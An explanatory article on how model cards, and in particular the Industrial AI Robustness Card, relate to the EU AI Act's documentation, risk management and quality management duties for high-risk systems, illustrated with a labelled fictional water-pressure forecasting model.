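# Model cards and the EU AI Act's quality and risk management duties for high-risk systems

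## What does the AI Act require of high-risk systems, and what is a model card?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules get stricter the more harm an AI system could do. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine forbidden practices, such as social scoring, and the lowest covers the many systems that pose little or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the forbidden practices. Companies may sell and use them, but only under the law's strictest conditions.

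A model card is a short document about a trained machine-learning model, covering what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. Developers were voluntarily writing model cards for years before the AI Act existed. The Act now requires them to produce a large amount of documentation, which raises the question of how much of it a model card already covers.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial mark-up showing the additions and deletions, is the most convenient way to read the amended Act in one piece. Article numbers in older commentary may be out of date. For instance, the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias moved from Article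 10(5) to Article 4a.

### Who has to comply

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 3 defines this as the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use. For example, a firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells there.

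Deployers have lighter duties, mostly set out in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and report problems back. They must also retain any logs they control, normally for at least six months.

Under Article 25, a company takes on all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one by giving it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

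The Act's high-risk rules apply to whole systems. This complicates the use of model cards, because a trained model is only one part of a system, alongside components such as the surrounding software, the hardware and the user interface. The team that trained the model and wrote its card may also work for a different company from the provider. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exemption for some open-source components. A model card is an obvious document for a supplier to share under such an agreement, but the provider remains answerable for the whole system.

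### Two ways to be high-risk

The first route covers products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product also needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve solely for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could still bring in a fair number of factory systems, because a faulty optimiser there can do physical damage.

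Annex I also has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. Almost none of them apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, and lawmakers are to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that makes an AI safety component for an industrial robot can therefore expect much the same duties under that regulation.

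The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each area in Annex III lists specific uses, so not everything in a school or a bank is high-risk. Scoring exams and assessing a person's creditworthiness are on the list, but detecting financial fraud is not. Article 6(3) also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must register the system. The exemption does not apply to any Annex III system that profiles people.

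### What the law requires of the system

Chapter III of the Act arranges the main duties in two layers. Articles 8 to 15 set out what must be true of the system, and Articles 16 to 18 set out what the provider's organisation must do. Article 8 is the general clause: the system must meet the requirements that follow, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. It also lets makers of Section A products fold their AI testing and paperwork into the files that product law already requires. The specific requirements are these:

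- Article 9 requires a risk management system, which is a continuous process running through the system's whole life. The provider must identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk, meaning whatever is left afterwards, is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it fixed in advance.
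- Article 10 covers the data for training, validation and testing. The provider must manage where the data came from, how people prepared it, what biases it may contain and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with all the requirements in this layer. It has to exist before the system goes on the market, stay up to date and contain at least the items in Annex IV. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
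- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically log events over its lifetime.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use, so that deployers know the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and the circumstances that could make it perform worse.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to override its output or stop it.
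- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings.

Several of these, such as intended purpose, test results and known limitations, are standard in model cards. Others, such as logging and the stop button, are software features that a card could only describe.

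### What the law requires of the provider

Article 16 lists the provider's duties. The provider must make sure that its system meets the requirements above, run a quality management system, keep its documents and logs, put the system through conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, and correct problems when they arise.

The quality management system required by Article 17 is the provider's broadest duty. The provider must have written policies, procedures and instructions covering at least thirteen aspects of its work, including design control, testing procedures and how often to carry them out, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and which managers and staff are responsible for what. The risk management system required by Article 9 is also one of the thirteen, which makes it part of the quality management system. Another is post-market monitoring, governed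 by Article 72, which means collecting and reviewing experience with the AI system once customers are using it. Small firms may scale these measures to their size but must keep the rigour needed for a compliant system.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical and quality management documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

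The two layers can fail separately. A provider could have an excellent, thoroughly tested model and still break the law because nobody in the company is responsible for acting on incident reports, a failure that no test result would reveal.

### When the duties start, and what will count as meeting them

None of Articles 8 to 18 binds anyone yet. The original plan was for the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus changed the dates:

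| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation give the reasons for the new dates. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, as was other guidance, and many of the national authorities and assessment arrangements were not in place on time. Under the old dates, companies would have had to comply before anyone had specified in technical terms what compliance required.

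The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the requirements for high-risk systems were excessive from the start, that the Omnibus is mostly cosmetic, and that the delay only gives the EU more time. "Mostly cosmetic" seems harsh for the machinery sector, which has moved to a different regime. The description fits Articles 9 to 17 better, because their core duties are almost unchanged. Providers who started early can therefore still use much of the documentation they prepared against the 2024 text.

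Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A dated, versioned model card could help a provider relying on the exemption show what the design was on the cut-off date.

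The late standards matter because EU product rules set the required result, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and EN 18286, on quality management, is part of that work. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to explain how its own solution meets the law, which is usually harder.

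A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale or into use. For most Annex III uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves. In other cases, an independent organisation called a notified body takes part. When providers assess their own systems, their own files are the main evidence if an authority later asks about compliance.

### Where model cards came from

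Model cards began as an attempt to show buyers how well AI models work for different groups of people. In the late 2010s, researchers kept finding that commercial AI products worked worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues later documented much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Buyers could not foresee these problems because models came with little or no information about their performance.

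A mostly Google-based team, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Their template has nine sections:

1. Model details, such as the developer, version, date and type of model
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
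3. Factors that could change performance
4. Metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the chosen factors
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The seventh section of the card, which breaks down a model's performance by group, was central to the proposal. One example card covered a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model wrongly detected smiles on older men much more often than on other groups, which a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A second card compared versions 1 and 5 of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Because a card for version 1 would have been badly wrong about version 5, the team wanted a new card with each release.

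Although the paper is mainly about fairness between groups of people, the "factors" section also covers instruments and environments, such as a different camera lens, poor lighting or humid air. Mitchell and colleagues noted that machine learning had no standard stress tests like those used in other industries. Later robustness cards began to fill this gap. One of them, the *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025), is built around such tests for industrial sensor data.

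The original template is in some places less strict than European law now is. It allows a model card to give only basic details about training data when fuller information "may not be possible to provide in practice", for example because the data is proprietary. Article 10 contains no such general exception for providers of high-risk systems.

Model cards are now widely used. *What's documented in AI?: Systematic Analysis of 32K AI Model Cards* (2024) lists web tools, guidebooks and school lessons for writing them. It found that cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model. Wide use doesn't mean the cards are complete, and a free-form template leaves much of the content up to the writer.

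### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

Two related proposals from 2018 come closer to the Act in certain respects. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet groups questions about a dataset under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They wanted people to read the questions before collecting any data, and they opposed automating the answers because the questions were partly meant to make the creators think. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet, and Annex IV of the Act uses the word "datasheets".

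*FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity from product regulation. This is a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models, because safe components can still form an unsafe system. The Act similarly focuses on systems. A supplier could add new test results to a FactSheet but never remove old ones, and any change to the service would require a new version. The paper proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, but the EU has since made a declaration of conformity compulsory for high-risk systems.

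The large AI laboratories later produced a related document, the system card, which is far longer than two pages. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other developers, including Anthropic, release them with new models. Much of their content concerns dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour and the safeguards around the model. System cards mostly describe general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter, so a company building a high-risk product on such a model would read the system card as a customer.

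### Documents, records and processes

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and called it "one transparency tool among many", to be used alongside others such as outside audits. They also intended the card to accompany a model after a separate, careful review had found that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gebru and colleagues likewise ruled out treating a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. Windmann and colleagues say that their robustness card covers the model, not the complete system, and is insufficient on its own for high-risk uses.

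These caveats rest on the difference between a document, a record and a process, which largely determines what a model card can do under the Act. A document states facts as they stood on a certain date. A record is proof that somebody did something or that something happened. A process is an arrangement that gets people to do the work repeatedly, whether or not anyone is watching.

Suppose the model card for the company's CV-sorting software gives an error rate of 6% for applicants over fifty, measured in March. The card is a document, and the figure is useful to have in it. An authority that doubts the figure will want to see a record, in this case the test report, dated and signed by the person responsible. If the company then retrains the model in September, it depends on the company's process whether anyone runs the test again, who looks at the result, and what happens if the error rate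 has doubled. The March card would look the same if the company had no such process.

The Act requires documents, records and processes. Article 11 requires technical documentation. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Annex IV adds test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Articles 9 and 17 require processes for risk management and quality management. These categories overlap, because the technical documentation must include a detailed description of the risk management system, and the quality management system must be in writing. A provider can therefore describe a risk management process that its staff never follow, which would meet Article 11's documentation requirement on that point but still breach Article 9.

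## What does a robustness card record, and how are its figures produced?

The Industrial AI Robustness Card (IARC) is a model card for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as pressure or temperature readings. Windmann and colleagues from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, Siemens and the Fraunhofer institute IOSB published it in December 2025 because they thought the existing options gave industrial developers too little guidance. Model cards and FactSheets listed what to record but offered little help with measuring it. Some technical standards cover measurement, but ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, deals with formal proofs about neural networks, and such proofs are impractical for most factory models. Other guidance was specific to image recognition or aviation.

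The IARC consists of a five-field card and a protocol, a sequence of measurements that the developer carries out to fill in the card.

### The five fields

The general information field gives the names of the model and the dataset, the version, the date, the provider and the setting in which the model will run. The version number matters because a company that retrains its model every few months soon has many cards and needs to know which one describes the model now in use.

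The intended use field covers what the model is for and what nobody should use it for.

The data field describes where the data came from, how the developers processed it and how good it is. It also contains the operating range, the conditions in which the model should work well. Windmann and colleagues call this range the operational design domain, a term from engineering. While the model is running, readings outside the range are an early sign that conditions have changed. During development, any part of the range that the training data doesn't cover is a good target for a stress test.

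The IARC differs most from the original model card in its evaluation field. This field records several performance measures, ideally with pass marks that the developer set beforehand, and figures on how far users can trust the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. It also records the results of stress tests, which should imitate real problems in a plant, such as a faulty sensor. Windmann and colleagues chose not to focus on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to the input calculated to fool the model, because they argue that such changes rarely occur in practice. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but it means the card has little on security, as they acknowledge.

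The limitations field lists known weaknesses, such as operating conditions in which the model performs badly or rare events that the developers could only simulate.

Software can generate the card's contents automatically and export them in a machine-readable format. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets, but in the IARC most of the thinking comes before the card is generated. Windmann and colleagues found that organising the data and test scenarios took most of the effort, and that generating the card was then fairly straightforward. However, a team could skip that thinking by copying its scenarios from the previous project, and the card would still look complete.

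### A water-pressure model as an example

The following example of the protocol, including its figures, is fictional. A company sells a model that forecasts the pressure in a city's water network and warns the control room of dangerous pressure. Pipes can burst if the pressure is too high, and dirty groundwater can enter through leaks if it is too low. The model uses recent sensor readings to produce a forecast and a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true pressure nine times out of ten.

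### Preparing the data

The protocol starts with data quality, before the developer trains a model. For every input, the developer calculates how many values are missing and some basic statistics, both before and after preprocessing. Checking both is useful because preprocessing can hide problems. For example, if a pressure sensor stopped working for a fifth of the year and the software filled the gaps with straight lines between the remaining readings, the processed data would have no missing values. The developer also compares different periods to see whether the data drifts.

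The developer next makes the results reproducible. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the developer fixes the random seeds, the starting numbers from which the computer generates those choices. The developer also records the exact version of the code and of each software library, and gives every dataset an identifier that links the raw data to its preprocessing and to how it was divided. These identifiers stay with the results. Another engineer can then rerun the test and should get the same or nearly the same figure.

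Dividing the data is the step that can most easily inflate a model's results on a time series. Developers normally train a model on one part of the data, use a second part (the validation set) to make choices about the model, and test it on a third. For many kinds of data, they can assign examples to the three parts at random. With water pressure, a random division would leave almost every test reading with a close match in the training data, because the reading at 10:05 is nearly the same as the one at 10:00. Worse, the model would have learned from readings taken after the ones it has to forecast, which is impossible in real use.

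Under the protocol, the developer therefore splits the data in time order, with the oldest for training and the newest for testing. The developer also discards the data in a gap between each part and the next, called a purge window. The water company could train on two years of readings, discard the following week's, and start the next part after that. Where the data comes in separate batches, as in a chemical plant, the developer can instead assign each whole batch to a single part.

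A time-ordered split can leave whole seasons out of the test, a drawback that the protocol doesn't discuss. If the test period runs from October to December, it misses summer, when people water their gardens and demand follows a different pattern. A provider with only a year or two of data has to choose between a clean split and a test that covers all the seasons.

### Setting the operating range and choosing scenarios

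Windmann and colleagues suggest two ways to define the operating range. Engineers can set acceptable limits for each sensor by hand, or software can derive the range from the training data with a kernel density estimate, which is essentially a smoothed histogram. The estimate shows how common each value was, and the range ends where values become very rare.

The two methods can give quite different results. Hand-set limits reflect what the plant might do, including conditions absent from the training data. A range drawn from the training data covers only the conditions the model was trained on, so it is a poor guide to what the city needs the model to handle. Setting limits for each sensor separately also misses unusual combinations. High pump speed and low pressure may each be normal, but together they could mean a burst main.

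The developer then compiles a scenario catalogue, a list of difficult situations for the stress tests. Under the protocol, these scenarios should use real data where possible, such as data from a particular machine, batch or operating mode. Real near-failures are rare, so developers often have to simulate them by adding faults or noise to ordinary readings. For the water model, the catalogue might include a sensor that drops out and one that always reads slightly wrong.

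After that, the developer measures how far each scenario departs from the training data. One tool for this is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares two sets of readings of the same quantity. For any pressure x, take the share of training readings at or below x and the share of scenario readings at or below x. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = maximum over all x of |training share at or below x − scenario share at or below x|

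Suppose 20% of the training readings and 50% of the scenario readings are at or below 3.6 bar. If no other pressure gives a bigger gap, the distance is 0.3. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The protocol also mentions the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the readings would have to move to turn one set into the other. It is measured in the sensor's units, so if the average pressure is 4 bar and a faulty sensor is always off by 2%, the distance is 0.08 bar. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for the same fault depends on how much the pressure normally varies. In a network with steady pressure, a 2% error could shift almost every reading out of the usual range and give a distance near 1, while in a network with big daily swings the distance would be near 0.

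The developer uses these distances to rank scenarios or inputs by how unusual they are. The distances don't measure how badly the model will perform, because a model can perform well on very unusual data and fail on data that looks almost normal, so the protocol then tests the model.

### Measuring uncertainty

A forecast of 4 bar is more useful if the operator knows whether the true value could plausibly be 5 bar. The protocol lets the developer choose how to estimate uncertainty, since the right method depends on the type of model and the computing power available. The developer may correct inaccurate estimates afterwards, but only using data separate from the test data, because adjusting the intervals on the test data would make the model look better than it is.

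For forecasts of a quantity, two measures belong together:

- Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. For a 90% interval it should be close to 90%.
- Width is the upper end of the interval minus the lower end, averaged over all forecasts.

A model can score well on coverage or interval width alone without being useful. One that always forecasts a pressure between 0 and 100 bar will have perfect coverage, but its intervals are too wide to help anyone. Very narrow intervals score well on width even if they are usually wrong.

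The interval score combines the two, and lower is better. It starts with the width and adds a penalty whenever the outcome falls outside:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

α is the share of outcomes expected to fall outside the interval, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and 2/α is 20. If a forecast has a 90% interval of 3.8 to 4.2 bar and the pressure turns out to be 4.3 bar, the width is 0.4 and the outcome is 0.1 above the interval, so the score is 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.4. If the pressure had been 4.1 bar, there would have been no penalty and the score would have been 0.4.

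A more cautious interval of 3.6 to 4.4 bar would have scored 0.8 in both cases, which is much better than 2.4 but twice as bad as 0.4. Over many forecasts, a model gets its best average score by giving intervals that match its real uncertainty. The multiplier depends on the interval's level, and is only 4 for a 50% interval because such an interval is expected to miss half the time. Windmann and colleagues recommend the weighted interval score or a similar measure, which combines intervals at several levels with the error of the central forecast.

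Other models classify things, for example as dangerous or safe, and attach a probability to each answer. For these the protocol includes the expected calibration error. The developer sorts the predictions into groups with similar stated confidence. In each group, the developer compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

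expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into two groups. The first has 800 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 93% of them are right. The second has 200 with an average confidence of 70%, and only 55% are right. The gaps are 2 and 15 percentage points, so the error, weighted by group size, is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 points. The model is badly overconfident about the smaller group, even though the overall error seems tolerable. Dangerous pressure is rare, so the predictions that matter most could easily be in a small group like this one. A reliability diagram, which the protocol also recommends, plots each group separately and would reveal the problem.

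### Testing at rising severity

In the stress tests, the developer runs the model on every scenario in the catalogue, recalculates all the performance and uncertainty measures, and compares them with the results on normal test data. For simulated faults, the developer repeats the test at several levels of severity and plots performance against it.

For the water model, the company simulates a sensor offset, in which every reading is wrong by the same percentage. Before the test, it set two limits. The mean forecast error must be no more than 0.08 bar, and the 90% intervals must contain at least 85% of outcomes.

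| Sensor offset | Mean error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 bar | 90% | Yes |
| 1% | 0.06 bar | 86% | Yes |
| 2% | 0.11 bar | 71% | No |
| 3% | 0.19 bar | 52% | No |

The model passes with an offset of 1% and fails with an offset of 2%. The error also grows faster as the offset increases. The first percentage point adds 0.02 bar, the second 0.05 and the third 0.08.

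The coverage figures are more worrying than the errors. At an offset of 3%, nearly half of the outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals, which should miss only one in ten. The operator would still see an interval labelled "90%", with no sign that its coverage had dropped. A model that became less accurate but widened its intervals to match would be much safer to work with.

The table also shows why more than one limit is useful. If performance changes evenly between the tested points, the mean error crosses its limit at an offset of about 1.4%, but coverage crosses its limit at about 1.07%. The pass at 1% therefore has almost no margin, and a company that checked only the error would miss this. A sensible next step would be to test at 1.5% or use a sensor with a guaranteed accuracy well under 1%.

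Windmann and colleagues want developers to identify the weakest scenarios and connect them to conditions in the operating range, so the company can decide whether to fix the problem, watch for it or accept the risk. They also suggest showing all scenarios on a radar plot, alongside results from earlier versions of the model. They allow a single overall robustness score as an alternative to the severity curves, but the curves seem clearly better for a safety-related system because a good average can hide a scenario in which the model fails completely.

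The protocol does not specify which limits are acceptable. The water company had to choose 0.08 bar and 85% itself, and a company that chose 0.2 bar and 50% could follow every step and report a pass on all four rows. Whether tests like these are enough to satisfy the Act is a separate legal question.

### The penicillin case

Windmann and colleagues tried the card on a soft sensor for penicillin production. A soft sensor is software that estimates something slow or expensive to measure from things that are easy to measure. Without one, drug manufacturing staff take samples to a laboratory, which costs money and delays the batch. This one forecasts the concentration of penicillin in a large fermentation tank. It uses an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, to forecast the next 30 time steps from the previous 90.

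The group released its code and a filled-in card with the paper. Users can click through the card's plots to see how well the training data covers the operating range, how each stress scenario differs from it and how robust each version of the model is. The text of the paper gives no error or coverage figures, though, so the case mainly shows that someone can fill in the card.

The demonstration was also fairly undemanding, because all the data came from IndPenSim, a simulator of an industrial fermentation, and not from a real plant with its own odd instruments. The filled-in card discloses this. It also notes that the scenario catalogue leaves out long periods of fouling (the build-up of deposits on equipment), rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the material fed into the process, all of which a plant engineer would probably want to know about. Nobody had used the model to control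 anything, so the card's value for monitoring a live system is also untested.

The paper describes no trial with auditors, regulators or a company outside the group, although the card is meant to provide evidence to other people. Its designers say the card takes little effort once the data is in order, but they were working on one tidy simulated dataset.

### Which of these systems is high-risk?

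There are good grounds to classify the water model as high-risk. Annex III of the Act covers safety components in the management and operation of water supply, and Recital 55 gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also list an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk, along with a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

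Under the draft, a safety component in critical infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the assessment should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm anyway. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the draft also requires the national government to have designated the operator as a critical entity under EU law. The same software would then be high-risk in one city but not in another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers whether they are designated, so a provider that sells to many cities would be wise to assume that at least one has a designated operator. In the invented example, the city's operator is designated and depends on the model's warnings, with no separate alarm as backup.

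That last assumption matters. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives many of the same examples, treats a system that warns electricity grid operators about coming outages as not high-risk, because it is only one of several precautions and the grid can run without it. But a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. It is hard to see a sharp line between the two. A provider of a water-pressure warning system could plausibly argue for either classification if the network also had independent alarms.

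By contrast, Annex III doesn't support classing the penicillin sensor as high-risk, although Windmann and colleagues state that soft sensors which inform manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing will "very likely" be high-risk under it. None of the annex's eight areas covers the manufacture of medicines, and the critical infrastructure entry is limited to digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission describes the list of uses as exhaustive, so a provider can't add drug production by analogy. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding medicine manufacture would take new legislation.

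The route through regulated products doesn't help either, because Annex I covers medical devices but not medicines. This is the main obstacle, and it would remain even if everyone agreed the sensor was important for safety.

The July 2026 changes make the authors' statement even harder to defend for some uses. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a soft sensor that only helps a factory get more penicillin from each tank has no safety function as the new Article 3(14) defines it, and Article 6(1a) excludes it as mere performance optimisation.

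Batch release is less clear-cut. If a wrong estimate could endanger patients by letting a bad batch reach them, Article 6(1b) would make the sensor a safety component despite the exclusion. But a safety component is high-risk only if it is also part of an Annex I product that needs an independent conformity assessment, or fits the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III. Pharmaceutical rules that treat the measurement as critical don't change this because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition of a safety component as independent of definitions in other laws.

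A system of this kind could still be high-risk under the product route in two cases. If "dosing" means deciding how much of a drug a patient receives, the software may itself be a medical device, and many such devices need an independent assessment. Some fermentation tanks are pressure equipment, which Annex I covers, so an AI system that protected the tank from bursting might also qualify. A sensor that estimates penicillin concentration fits neither case.

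The guidelines could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and extended the deadline for comments to 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a news round-up from 24 November, mentions no adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Act's own text leaves medicine production out of Annex III, and guidelines cannot add it.

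Classification also depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission determines from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation together. The penicillin card limits the model to research and benchmarking on simulated fermentations and rules out use in production, which on its own would keep the model outside the high-risk rules. A commercial provider couldn't rely on such a restriction if its brochures advertised the product for running a factory. Whoever fills in the intended use field of a robustness card therefore has to check it against what the sales department tells customers.

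Drug makers will need careful documentation in any case. Windmann and colleagues note that the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice apply to tools that affect product quality or patient safety. For AI systems, they cite Annex 22, a new annex to those rules that the EU put out for consultation in July 2025. For a penicillin sensor, these rules are a much better reason to fill in a robustness card than Annex III of the AI Act.

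## Which items of the required technical documentation can the card fill?

If the water-pressure model is part of a high-risk system, its provider must prepare technical documentation before the first sale. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents in nine points. The first two points have eight lettered items each, which together with the other seven points makes 23 items. The Digital Omnibus did not change this list, so the text on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page is still current.

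Providers should work from the official text, because some websites paraphrase it loosely. INNOQ's *Technical Documentation for High-Risk AI Systems*, for example, lists only four items for point 1 under the heading "Legal Text". A provider that relied on it would leave out the hardware, the user interface and the instructions for use.

Companies must supply the listed items only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a company that sells only software doesn't need product photographs. Supplying every applicable item may not be enough, because the European Commission's *Article 11* page states that the documentation must also be clear and comprehensive enough for authorities to check compliance.

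### The 23 items

The verdicts below assume the fictional water company follows the IARC protocol and completes every field of the card carefully. "Filled" means the card contains everything the item requires. "Partly filled" means it contains some of it. "Not filled" means the card has no field for the subject, although some of its figures may help whoever writes that part of the documentation.

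| Item | What the provider must document | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Intended purpose, provider's name, system version and its relation to earlier versions | Partly filled | The card gives the purpose and version of the model, not of the whole system |
| 1(b) | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software | Not filled | No field for the sensor network or the control room's other software |
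| 1(c) | Versions of relevant software and firmware, and any update requirements | Partly filled | The protocol records code and library versions, but not firmware or update requirements |
| 1(d) | The forms in which customers get the system, such as a download or an online service | Not filled | No field |
| 1(e) | The hardware that the system should run on | Not filled | No field |
| 1(f) | Photographs or illustrations, if the system is a component of a product | Not filled | No field, though the item may not apply |
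| 1(g) | Basic description of the user interface | Not filled | No field for screens or alarms |
| 1(h) | Instructions for use, and a basic description of the user interface | Not filled | The card has material for the instructions but cannot replace them |
| 2(a) | Development methods and steps, including any pre-trained systems or outside tools | Partly filled | The card covers data preparation and training, but not the rest of the software |
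| 2(b) | Design: general logic, main choices and reasons, what the system optimises, expected output, trade-offs | Partly filled | The card names the type of model and its target, but has no field for reasons or trade-offs |
| 2(c) | System architecture, and the computing resources used in development | Not filled | No field |
| 2(d) | Datasheets on the training methods and data | Filled | The data field covers what the water model needs |
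| 2(e) | Assessment of the human oversight measures needed | Not filled | The card gives uncertainty intervals, but no assessment of how operators will use them |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | Not filled | The card compares past versions only |
| 2(g) | Validation and testing, with logs and signed reports | Partly filled | The card has methods and results, but no logs or signatures |
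| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Not filled | No field |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy, sources of risk, human oversight, input data | Partly filled | The card covers the model's accuracy and limits, but not harm to people or oversight |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Partly filled | The card lists the metrics without requiring reasons |
| 5 | The risk management system | Not filled | Test results feed into this process, but the card doesn't describe it |
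| 6 | Relevant changes during the system's life | Partly filled | Successive cards show changes to the model only |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions | Not filled | No field |
| 8 | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Not filled | This is a separate, signed legal document |
| 9 | The system for monitoring performance after sale, including the plan | Not filled | The card has limits to monitor against, but no monitoring arrangements |

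The card fills one item, partly fills eight and doesn't fill the other fourteen. Some of these verdicts are debatable. For instance, 1(a) could count as filled if the system were little more than the model with a user interface. The official text also lists a description of the user interface twice, in 1(g) and 1(h), so the same gap is counted twice. Without the duplicate and the item on photographs, the card would still contribute to only nine of 21 items.

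### Data

Item 2(d) calls for datasheets that describe the provider's training methods and training data, including where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned.

The IARC has a place for all of this except labelling. The water model doesn't need labels because it learns to forecast pressure, and the sensor's next readings provide the right answers. A company whose staff had labelled thousands of photographs would have to describe that work too, so its verdict would be "partly filled".

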